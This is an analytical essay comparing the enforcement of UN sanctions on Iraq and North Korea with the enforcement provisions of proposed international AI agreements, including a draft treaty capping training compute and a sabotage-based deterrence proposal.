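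## Iraq and North Korea under the heaviest United Nations sanctions

The Security Council imposed much heavier sanctions on Iraq and North Korea than the UN sanctions that returned on Iran in 2025, which left Iran free to sell oil. It banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and by the end of 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's exports and capped its oil imports. Iraq got rid of its banned weapons, but few governments believed it had, and the United States and Britain invaded in 2003 to disarm it. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons and had about 60 warheads by January 2026.

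### The cease-fire terms of 1991

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which passed on 3 April by 12 votes to 1 with two abstentions, set the terms of the cease-fire. Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and the plants that made them. It also had to give up all work on nuclear weapons and surrender any nuclear material it could use in them. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where.

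The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to deal with Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs, and made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear program. Inspectors under most treaties watch a state destroy its own weapons, but UNSCOM could pick sites that Iraq had not declared, take possession of what it found there and destroy it.

The resolution kept the sanctions in place to put pressure on Iraq. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a fund to compensate Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The test for lifting the ban on selling goods to Iraq, which exempted medicine and food, was vaguer. The Council would review that ban every sixty days in light of the government's "policies and practices".

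Iraq also faced the threat of force. In 1990 the Council had authorized the coalition to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait. The United States and Britain later argued that a serious breach of the cease-fire terms in resolution 687 revived that authority. Most other governments thought only the Council could decide this, because the resolution left any further steps to it.

### What the inspectors destroyed

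By March 1998 the inspectors had overseen the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and over 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it, according to UNSCOM (1998). They had also demolished Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The IAEA uncovered and dismantled a large secret uranium enrichment program that its routine inspections had missed before the war. By early 1994 it had removed the last weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq.

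Iraq often obstructed the inspectors and gave way when it expected an attack. In October 1998 it stopped all cooperation with UNSCOM. It backed down two weeks later, when American bombers were already in the air, and President Bill Clinton called them back. In December UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and the United States and Britain bombed about a hundred targets over four days. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them return for almost four years. The bombing ended the access that the threat of force had produced, and Koch and colleagues judge the operation counterproductive.

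### Why few governments believed Iraq

Iraq lied in its first declaration. It listed 48 operational missiles when it had 85 more, and 30 chemical or biological warheads when it had 45 more, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). It declared no biological weapons. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had held weapons back, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer.

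Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its banned weapons was largely true but hard to prove. By destroying them without supervision, Iraq had breached resolution 687 and lost the best evidence that it was disarming. The inspectors dug up missile fragments and eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. They could not account for liquids that Iraq said it had poured into the ground. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq also failed to account for thousands of chemical warheads that it said it had used, lost or destroyed.

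Until July 1995, Iraq denied having an offensive biological weapons program. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered all the weapons destroyed, but the inspectors had just learned how much Iraq could conceal. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that "Iraq's disclosure statements have never been complete".

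Saddam was trying to persuade the Council that the weapons were gone, but he also had a reason to leave some doubt. American investigators who questioned him and his officials after the invasion concluded that he wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think he might still have chemical weapons.

### Sanctions with no certain end

Because the Council had to agree that Iraq had disarmed, an American or British veto could keep the oil ban in place indefinitely. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Washington could find some support for this position in the vaguer test for sales to Iraq, but not in the condition for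 lifting the oil ban, which did not depend on who governed the country.

A penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if compliance would end the penalty. Iraqi officials said in 1998 that they had no reason to go on admitting inspectors if the sanctions would stay regardless, and their argument had some merit. But doubt about whether the sanctions would end does not explain the original deception, because Iraq filed its false declaration in April 1991, before Bush's remark. Iraq also had something to gain from a clean report. Koch and colleagues note that several Council members wanted to resume normal and profitable relations with Iraq after a few years, and such a report would have made the American position much harder to hold.

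### The invasion of 2003

By September 2002 the United States was openly preparing for war, and Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. In November the Council unanimously found Iraq in material breach, offered it a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, then carried out more than 700 inspections. It found no stockpiles, but it found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical munitions. It was destroying the missiles when it had to leave.

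The United States and Britain sought a second resolution, but they could not get the nine votes they needed, and France threatened a veto. They invaded without one on 20 March 2003, relying on the Council's 1990 authorization of force. France, Russia and many other governments replied that the Council had to judge whether Iraq had taken its final opportunity to comply, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan later called the war illegal.

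The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq after the invasion. Its 2004 report found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, had ended its nuclear program the same year and had no stockpiles in 2003. Troops did find several thousand old chemical shells, mostly corroded, from before 1991. The report also concluded that Saddam hoped to restart some programs once sanctions ended.

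Inspections and sanctions had therefore disarmed Iraq and kept it disarmed, despite its obstruction and without changing its leader's aims. Koch and colleagues write that the invasion resolved the compliance issues, but that "the price was enormous". Iraq Body Count, which records documented deaths, counted more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths by the end of 2011. The Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, which was reasonable because Iraq had lied so often. But Iraq had kept no reliable records and could not prove that it had destroyed its anthrax, so the governments that wanted war could treat every gap in its account as evidence of hidden weapons.

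### The dispute over child deaths

Before 1990 Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food (Dyson and Cetorelli 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*). The government started rationing when sanctions began. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine, but Iraq objected to UN control of the money and did not accept such an arrangement until 1996. A UN-appointed inquiry later found that Saddam's government took about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges under the program.

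In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a survey suggesting that about half a million more young children had died in Iraq between 1991 and 1998 than would have died if earlier progress in reducing child deaths had continued. Iraqi government workers had done the interviews. Three later surveys, by UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the World Health Organization, found no such jump in deaths (Pacific Standard, *The Iraq Sanctions Myth*). Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had rigged the earlier results to get the sanctions lifted, and their university, LSE (2017), called the rigging a "masterful fraud" when it announced their finding.

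*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the human rights campaign group GICJ, rejects this and defends the high figure. Researchers had disagreed even before the fraud charge. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of health in Iraq, cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra child deaths from the war and sanctions in 1991–98, and another of no more than 68,000 in 1991–96. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a 2023 review of research on many countries, deals separately with four studies that relied on the suspect surveys, and warns that sanctions can themselves make health records worse.

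The figure of half a million is probably wrong, because the later surveys are better evidence: Saddam's officials did not run them. The harm was still clearly serious. According to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, Iraq's health ministry estimated that health funds fell by 90 percent in the 1990s, and child malnutrition rose. But income per person had already fallen 57 percent during the war with Iran, according to the same study, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the sanctions caused.

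Whether or not it was true, the high figure turned public opinion in many countries against the sanctions and helped persuade the Council to rely on asset freezes and narrow bans instead. The Council had also imposed near-total trade embargoes on Yugoslavia in 1992 and Haiti in 1994, but it did not impose trade limits this broad again until it sanctioned North Korea.

### North Korea refuses an inspection

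North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center, that appeared to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council.

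The referral took less than two months, far less than Iran's a decade later, but it achieved little. Bunn and Rhinelander report in *NPT Withdrawal* that most Council members were ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not make nuclear weapons. China objected, and the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, but North Korea did not let them in.

After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The crisis returned in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor and so destroyed much of the evidence of its past plutonium production. The United States drew up plans to bomb the site and sought UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. In June, former president Jimmy Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, who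 agreed to negotiate.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and arranged for an international group to build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. North Korea did not have to open the two disputed sites until much of this construction was complete, so it received benefits while still in breach of its safeguards agreement.

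Even so, the deal limited North Korea's capability more than any later penalty did. North Korea made no plutonium for eight years and never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year. But it secretly began acquiring the means to enrich uranium. After American officials confronted it in October 2002, the fuel shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

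### Leaving the treaty to escape it

Article X of the NPT allows withdrawal on the same "supreme interests" ground as the treaties between Washington and Moscow. A withdrawing state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Its safeguards agreement normally ends when it leaves, so inspectors lose their legal right of entry when they need it most. A state can therefore acquire nuclear technology as a member, build what it needs under inspection and then leave.

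American and Soviet negotiators copied most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground, and added the requirements to notify the Council and state reasons. Brazil complained that these additions would limit the right to withdraw. The Soviet delegate agreed, but said the Council's responsibility for peace justified the change. Bunn and Rhinelander infer that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it, if it finds a threat to the peace. They are probably right about the law, since the Council has these powers under Chapter VII whatever the treaty says, but it would have to vote to use them.

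In 2003 China again opposed Security Council action and insisted on talks, which it hosted from April. The Council imposed no penalty and did not even require North Korea to keep its obligations while members considered its reasons for withdrawing from the NPT. China did not want its neighbor to collapse, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. NPT members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

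Governments and experts have since tried to make leaving less attractive. In 2004 France proposed that a state remain responsible for violations it committed as a member, and that it return nuclear materials, equipment and technology it had acquired from others. Germany wanted everything a state had obtained through membership to stay under safeguards forever, and proposed barring states in breach from withdrawing. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general recommended immediate inspections of any state that gave notice of withdrawal.

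The first French idea largely restates existing law, because leaving a treaty does not erase liability for earlier breaches. Requiring a state to return what it had gained would do little to punish North Korea, which, Bunn and Rhinelander point out, had little to return. It had copied its Yongbyon reactor from a published British design and probably fueled it with its own uranium. The penalty would do much more harm to a country that relies on imported reactors. Many developing countries regard withdrawal as a sovereign right that others cannot restrict without amending the treaty, and they oppose any new limits on it.

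In 2009 the Council endorsed part of this program in resolution 1887. It affirmed that states stay responsible for violations committed before they leave the NPT, and encouraged suppliers to require the return of their exports. Ramberg (2009), in *How to Halt the Spread of Nukes*, dismissed the return of imports as "Pollyannish" and proposed a fixed timetable for violators instead. The Council would cut off trade in the third week and air travel in the fifth, impose a blockade in the seventh, and take military action in the ninth. A penalty this certain might deter a weak state. But the permanent members would have to commit in advance to a possible war with a country they might want to protect, and none has shown any interest in doing so. NPT members have not agreed on an alternative either. Their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according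 to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

### Sanctions after the bomb

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously banned the sale of heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods to the country. It did so more than thirteen years after the IAEA's referral. Kittrie notes that these sanctions were weaker than some the Council had imposed for lesser threats. The Council tightened them after later tests but left most ordinary trade unrestricted until 2016.

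In 2016, after two more nuclear tests, the Security Council began to limit North Korean exports such as coal and iron. In August 2017, after North Korea first tested missiles that could reach the United States, the Council banned exports of coal, iron and seafood. It added textiles in September, after the sixth nuclear test, and food, machinery and wood in December, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). In December it also limited North Korea's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and of crude to four million, and ordered all countries to send North Korean workers home within two years. China and Russia voted for all these measures.

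The sanctions affected trade immediately. The table combines figures from the Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019) and The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026) with SIPRI's warhead estimates. SIPRI's earlier estimates are rough and are based mainly on how much bomb material North Korea had.

| Year | Exports | Imports | Estimated warheads the following January |
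|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.77 billion | $3.78 billion | 10–20 |
| 2018 | $0.24 billion | $2.60 billion | 20–30 |
| 2025 | $0.47 billion | $2.66 billion | About 60 |

SIPRI estimates that North Korea has enough material for at least 30 more warheads. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave a figure of "a few dozen" in April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In June, North Korea unveiled another plant, which South Korea believes enriches uranium.

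The sanctions gave the United States something to offer in negotiations. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the Security Council lifted its main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Donald Trump refused, partly because North Korea had other enrichment sites. Nobody has since tested whether a smaller exchange would have worked. A year later Kim closed the border to keep out Covid, and North Korea's trade fell below $1 billion. A government willing to cut off so much of its own trade can probably withstand more sanctions. The closure also makes it almost impossible to measure how much the sanctions have harmed ordinary North Koreans.

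North Korea also has income that trade figures don't include. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) cites an American estimate that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, over four times what it earned from exports. It has also sold Russia shells and missiles and sent troops to fight Ukraine. China accounts for 98 percent of North Korea's recorded trade, and in April 2026 monthly trade between the two countries reached its highest level since December 2017, Ji reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

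### Why Iraq disarmed and North Korea did not

Iraq had just lost a war, and inspectors arrived within weeks. Iraq destroyed most of its hidden weapons in the summer of 1991, when the sanctions were only a year old, so fear of being caught by inspectors probably mattered more than economic hardship. Iraq also depended on oil exports, which went through a few pipelines and ports that other countries could close. North Korea has a long border with China and has had no inspectors since 2009. Its artillery can hit Seoul, the South Korean capital, which made attacking it very dangerous even before it had nuclear weapons.

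Another difference is that Iraq was sanctioned before it could build a nuclear weapon, while the full sanctions on North Korea came eleven years after its first nuclear test. By then the Council was asking Kim to give up a weapon he already had and believed his survival depended on. North Korean statements have cited the fall of Saddam and of Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his nuclear program in 2003, as proof that disarming is fatal. North Korea had wanted the bomb long before either man fell, so their fate at most hardened its position. Still, the invasion of Iraq after it had in fact disarmed gives other governments a reason not to disarm.

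### The end of the expert panel

In December 2017, the Security Council promised to cut North Korea's oil imports further if it launched another long-range missile. North Korea did so in 2022, and that May the United States proposed the cut. Thirteen members voted in favor, but Russia and China vetoed it. The promised cut required a new vote, unlike the return of sanctions under the snapback procedure for Iran.

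Russia then shut down the panel of eight experts that had reported on evasion of the North Korea sanctions since 2009. The Council had renewed the panel's mandate each year, but on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with China abstaining. The panel closed on 30 April, though the sanctions stayed in force. Russia said the sanctions were outdated and had asked for an expiry date on them. The panel had also been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia.

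In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work. It has published three reports. The first, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who take remote computer jobs under false identities. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* cites the second report's finding that hackers took $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rated that report among the most comprehensive on the subject.

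The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out in September. It estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, long after the 2019 deadline for sending them home, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China. Russia had 15,000 to 30,000, some of whom were building military drones, and it disguised many as students. The ranges are wide because workers are hard to count in countries that will not help. The team warned 35 governments before publishing and included replies that gave new information.

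Unlike the panel, the team has no Chinese or Russian members who could hold up its findings, so it can accuse both countries without asking them. Their absence also lets both countries dismiss it as a Western project, and Security Council Report notes that some Council members do not think it carries the authority of a UN body. The team has no UN mandate to press other countries for information. The UN committee in charge of the sanctions still existed in August 2026, but it had no chair.

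The reports have led to some penalties. In October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's hacking and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). North Korea's foreign ministry replied that pressure would not affect its status as a nuclear weapons state. Most of the workers are in China and Russia, and only the Chinese and Russian governments can send them home.

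## How proposed AI agreements would deal with violators

None of the best-known international agreements on AI penalizes a state that breaks it. Researchers have proposed stricter ones, and the fullest draft would let member states bomb a data center that was training a forbidden model. It draws heavily on arms control treaties and includes some of the features that have protected powerful violators of those treaties.

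### Agreements without penalties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report to a conference of members and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The conference can make recommendations but cannot fine or suspend violators. The treaty excludes national defense and lets parties exempt work that protects their national security, so it would not cover a military AI project.

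In November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised common methods for testing advanced models and faster warnings about serious incidents, and the developers promised to be able to shut their models down. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking these promises. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. In September, Donald Trump had brought American executives together to sign their own agreement, which relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The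 Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

As reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposals for managing AI risks include no penalty for governments. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, wants governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggests starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He told the Security Council on 24 November that AI companies must be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

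The European Union's AI Act is a partial exception. If a member state fails to apply it, the European Commission can take that state to the EU's court, which can eventually fine it. But the Act is a law within a union whose members accepted a common court long before they regulated AI, and the United States and China share no such court.

These agreements require little of governments, so the lack of penalties has not mattered much yet. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that treaties in general have a greater need for penalties when states would gain more by cheating. A ban on training the most powerful models would require much more of governments than any of these agreements does.

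### The fullest draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a ban, in fifteen articles with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

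Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it, so the draft limits the computing used in training, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

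The draft uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit of computing power. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, continuously monitored facilities. They would also have to stop research that makes training much more efficient.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would handle daily work, but each Council member could veto its decisions. A complaint about a hidden site would go through these steps:

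| Step | Who decides or acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the complaint | Accused state | 36 hours |
| Explain the activity | Accused state | 5 days |
| Order a challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | None |
| Open the site | Accused state | 24 hours after the order |
| Find a violation and choose a penalty | Executive Council, by consensus | None |

Under Article XI, the Council could penalize a country by requiring more monitoring or tighter limits on its AI work, making it give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "protective actions" under Article XII.

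Protective actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware and facilities. Any member with credible evidence of forbidden work could take them against members or non-members without the Council's permission. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and end once the threat was gone. The acting state would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Article XII rules out using such an action to seize territory or change a regime.

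Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from five earlier security agreements, and noted that relying on outside bodies for enforcement can lead to deadlock, as it did over Syria. They asked how much enforcement an AI institution should do itself, and how much it should leave to the Security Council or individual states. The proposal by Scher and colleagues leaves very little to the Security Council. Its Executive Council could impose substantial penalties on its own, but only if the United States and China agreed. Otherwise, enforcement would fall to individual states.

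### Either founding member could block a case

The draft does not require an accused Council member to abstain. The United States or China could therefore refuse a challenge inspection on its own territory and then block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Either could protect an ally the same way. This gives both countries the protection that the veto gives permanent members of the UN Security Council.

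Scher and colleagues say they modeled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed the default. According to Wasil and colleagues, an inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it, whereas the AI draft requires every Council member to agree before an inspection can go ahead. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, though the technical body would keep lists of approved names to speed up approval.

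The consensus rule matters less at declared sites, where monitoring would be continuous and would not require a vote for each visit. The rule would even make restraint easier there, because either country's inspectors could stop a training run by withholding approval. The snapback procedure for Iran worked similarly, since disagreement among the powers would restore the restrictions. But under the draft's rules for hidden sites and penalties, disagreement would protect the violator.

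There is a reasonable political case for consensus, since neither the United States nor China is likely to sign an agreement that lets other countries send inspectors into its military data centers. Scher and colleagues also let both countries run their own verification programs, using everything the technical body learns. If the Council deadlocked, the injured side would therefore still have evidence of a breach but no one to appeal to, as the United States did when it accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty.

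Requiring consensus has also caused trouble in groups with many members. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary 1996 agreement on controlling exports of weapons and sensitive technology. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct updates to the arrangement's control lists. Other members have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement, which has no procedure for expelling a member.

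The draft could fix part of this problem by giving each founding member a fixed number of challenge inspections a year that the other could not block. New START allowed each side eighteen inspections a year without a vote on each one. The AI draft already caps challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country, so it could turn that cap into a quota. A government could still refuse to admit inspectors, but the refusal would then be a clear breach. This change would help with evidence but would not make a founding member accept a penalty.

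### How long a violation would take

An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second in the standard number format that the draft uses, but training rarely gets more than about half of that. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the time needed is

seconds = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 5 × 10¹⁴).

The table applies this to three clusters. The smallest is the largest the draft allows outside monitored facilities.

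| H100 chips | 10²³ FLOP (limit for further training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 145 days | 4 years | About 400 years |
| 1,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is a realistic danger. The chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether agencies can find ones with 1,000.

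Such a cluster would reach the limit for new models in 23 days. If another government complained on the first day, the accused state would have to explain itself by day 5. Inspectors could enter on day 6 if the Council ordered an inspection immediately. But if other governments noticed the cluster only on day 18, the run would be over before the inspectors arrived. A forbidden run on an existing model would end before the explanation was due.

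These deadlines are still far shorter than those in the older treaties. Snapback took thirty days from the European notice to the return of sanctions, a week longer than the training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days to answer a query, which Scher and colleagues halved because AI changes so quickly. But they set no deadline for the Council's own decisions, and much of the delay in the Iranian and Syrian cases came while governments were deciding what to do.

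The calculation assumes that the chips are well connected and run without long interruptions, and that the violator already has its data and software. Scher and colleagues assume a less precise number format that makes the chips about twice as fast, so they estimate that 16 chips would take two years instead of four. With the same format, the run on 1,000 chips would take about 12 days.

Scher and colleagues also set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, whereas the example treats the limit itself as the point of danger. A violator that had just passed the limit would have a model trained with less computing than some freely available ones. The hidden cluster would need six years to reach a hundred times the limit, long enough for a slow institution to act. But this margin would shrink if researchers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that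 the computing needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued despite the research ban, after four years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that now takes about eighty times as much computing.

The last row of the table shows a more dangerous case, in which a government openly expels the inspectors from a large declared data center. The government could pass the limit within hours and reach a hundred times the limit in 23 days. Other countries would know immediately, so the outcome would depend on how fast they could agree to act. Scher and colleagues concede that they might not have enough time if AI chips still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give them a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues judge that strong verification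 and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Better inspections can provide strong verification, but the will to enforce has been much scarcer under earlier treaties.

### Self-defense against a training run

Article XII bases protective actions on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country, and that it could arrive too quickly for countries to wait before acting. If they are right, a state that waited for an armed attack would be too late to protect itself.

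That is a moral and strategic argument, and the law does not clearly support it. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may act before an armed attack if one is imminent, but a training run is not an attack. The developer may intend no harm, and other governments may disagree about whether the model would be dangerous. The draft defines any unauthorized AI development beyond the agreed limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, which removes the need to prove intent. But that definition does not make a breach of the agreement an armed attack under the Charter.

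Members could argue that they had consented to such strikes in advance. A comparable clause in the African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in member states in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But consent of this kind is controversial, and a government under attack would probably withdraw it. Article XII also applies to countries outside the agreement, which would not have consented.

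Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents, but say that precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it would work. The results in these two cases were not encouraging. Both attacks led to inspectors losing access, and in Iran more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was left unaccounted for. A member that bombed a data center would destroy the chips, but the owner might already have copied the model elsewhere and would have little reason to admit inspectors afterwards.

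The greatest danger would be a strike by one nuclear power on another. Members would promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation and not to retaliate against it. But a government that had already broken the agreement to win a military advantage would be unlikely to keep that promise after foreign missiles hit its territory. It also could not know at first whether the strike was limited to AI or the start of a wider war. Washington and Beijing would both understand this, so their threats to strike would be much less credible against each other than against a weaker country.

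Because training can be fast, a state that suspected a run might finish within three weeks would feel more pressure to strike on incomplete evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain treated gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons as proof of stockpiles that did not exist, and invaded. The Executive Council would review a strike afterwards, but a founding member could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

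### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a similar threat without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the AI company Scale AI. They expect rival powers to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. Fear of these attacks would keep every state from trying.

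Under the proposal, each state decides for itself when the danger is serious enough to act, so a deadlocked council can't prevent a response. Much of the sabotage could be covert, which lets both sides avoid a public confrontation. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on which responses are more severe than others, and to build data centers far from cities. Scher and colleagues chose not to require remote sites, partly because they think states could disable most data centers without much harm to people nearby.

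Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this scheme requires a state to attack first, over an AI project its rival is still developing, and to destroy enough of the project to matter. A nuclear-armed state can usually count on being able to retaliate, but no state can be sure of finding and stopping every copy of a rival's AI project.

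In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals can see a large data center from space but not a better algorithm. A state could therefore miss an important advance or attack over an unimportant one. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, had also criticized the scheme's vague trigger that year, because deterrence works poorly when nobody knows which act will bring a response.

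The treaty sets a clearer limit than the looser scheme, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its declarations and inspections would give both sides a better idea of whether someone had crossed it. Defenders of the looser scheme can answer that rivals lived with vague lines during the Cold War, and that sabotage will be tempting whether or not anyone signs a treaty. That is probably true of spying and minor cyberattacks, but it does not mean the threat of sabotage would stop a government that believed it was months away from a decisive advantage and had hardened its data centers against attack.

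### Reputation and the right to leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case with weaker enforcement, in which no signatory can shut down another's AI development. Finke argues that the great powers would then face only minor material penalties for violating an agreement, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke presents this as the pessimistic case, and adds that reputation matters most to states that expect to keep trading with others.

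Concern for reputation has restrained governments that wanted something from those judging them, such as Gorbachev's when it gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar. It did little to restrain the Soviet biological weapons program or Assad. Cheating also doesn't damage a state's reputation until someone exposes it, and a state that expected AI to make it dominant might stop caring what its trading partners thought.

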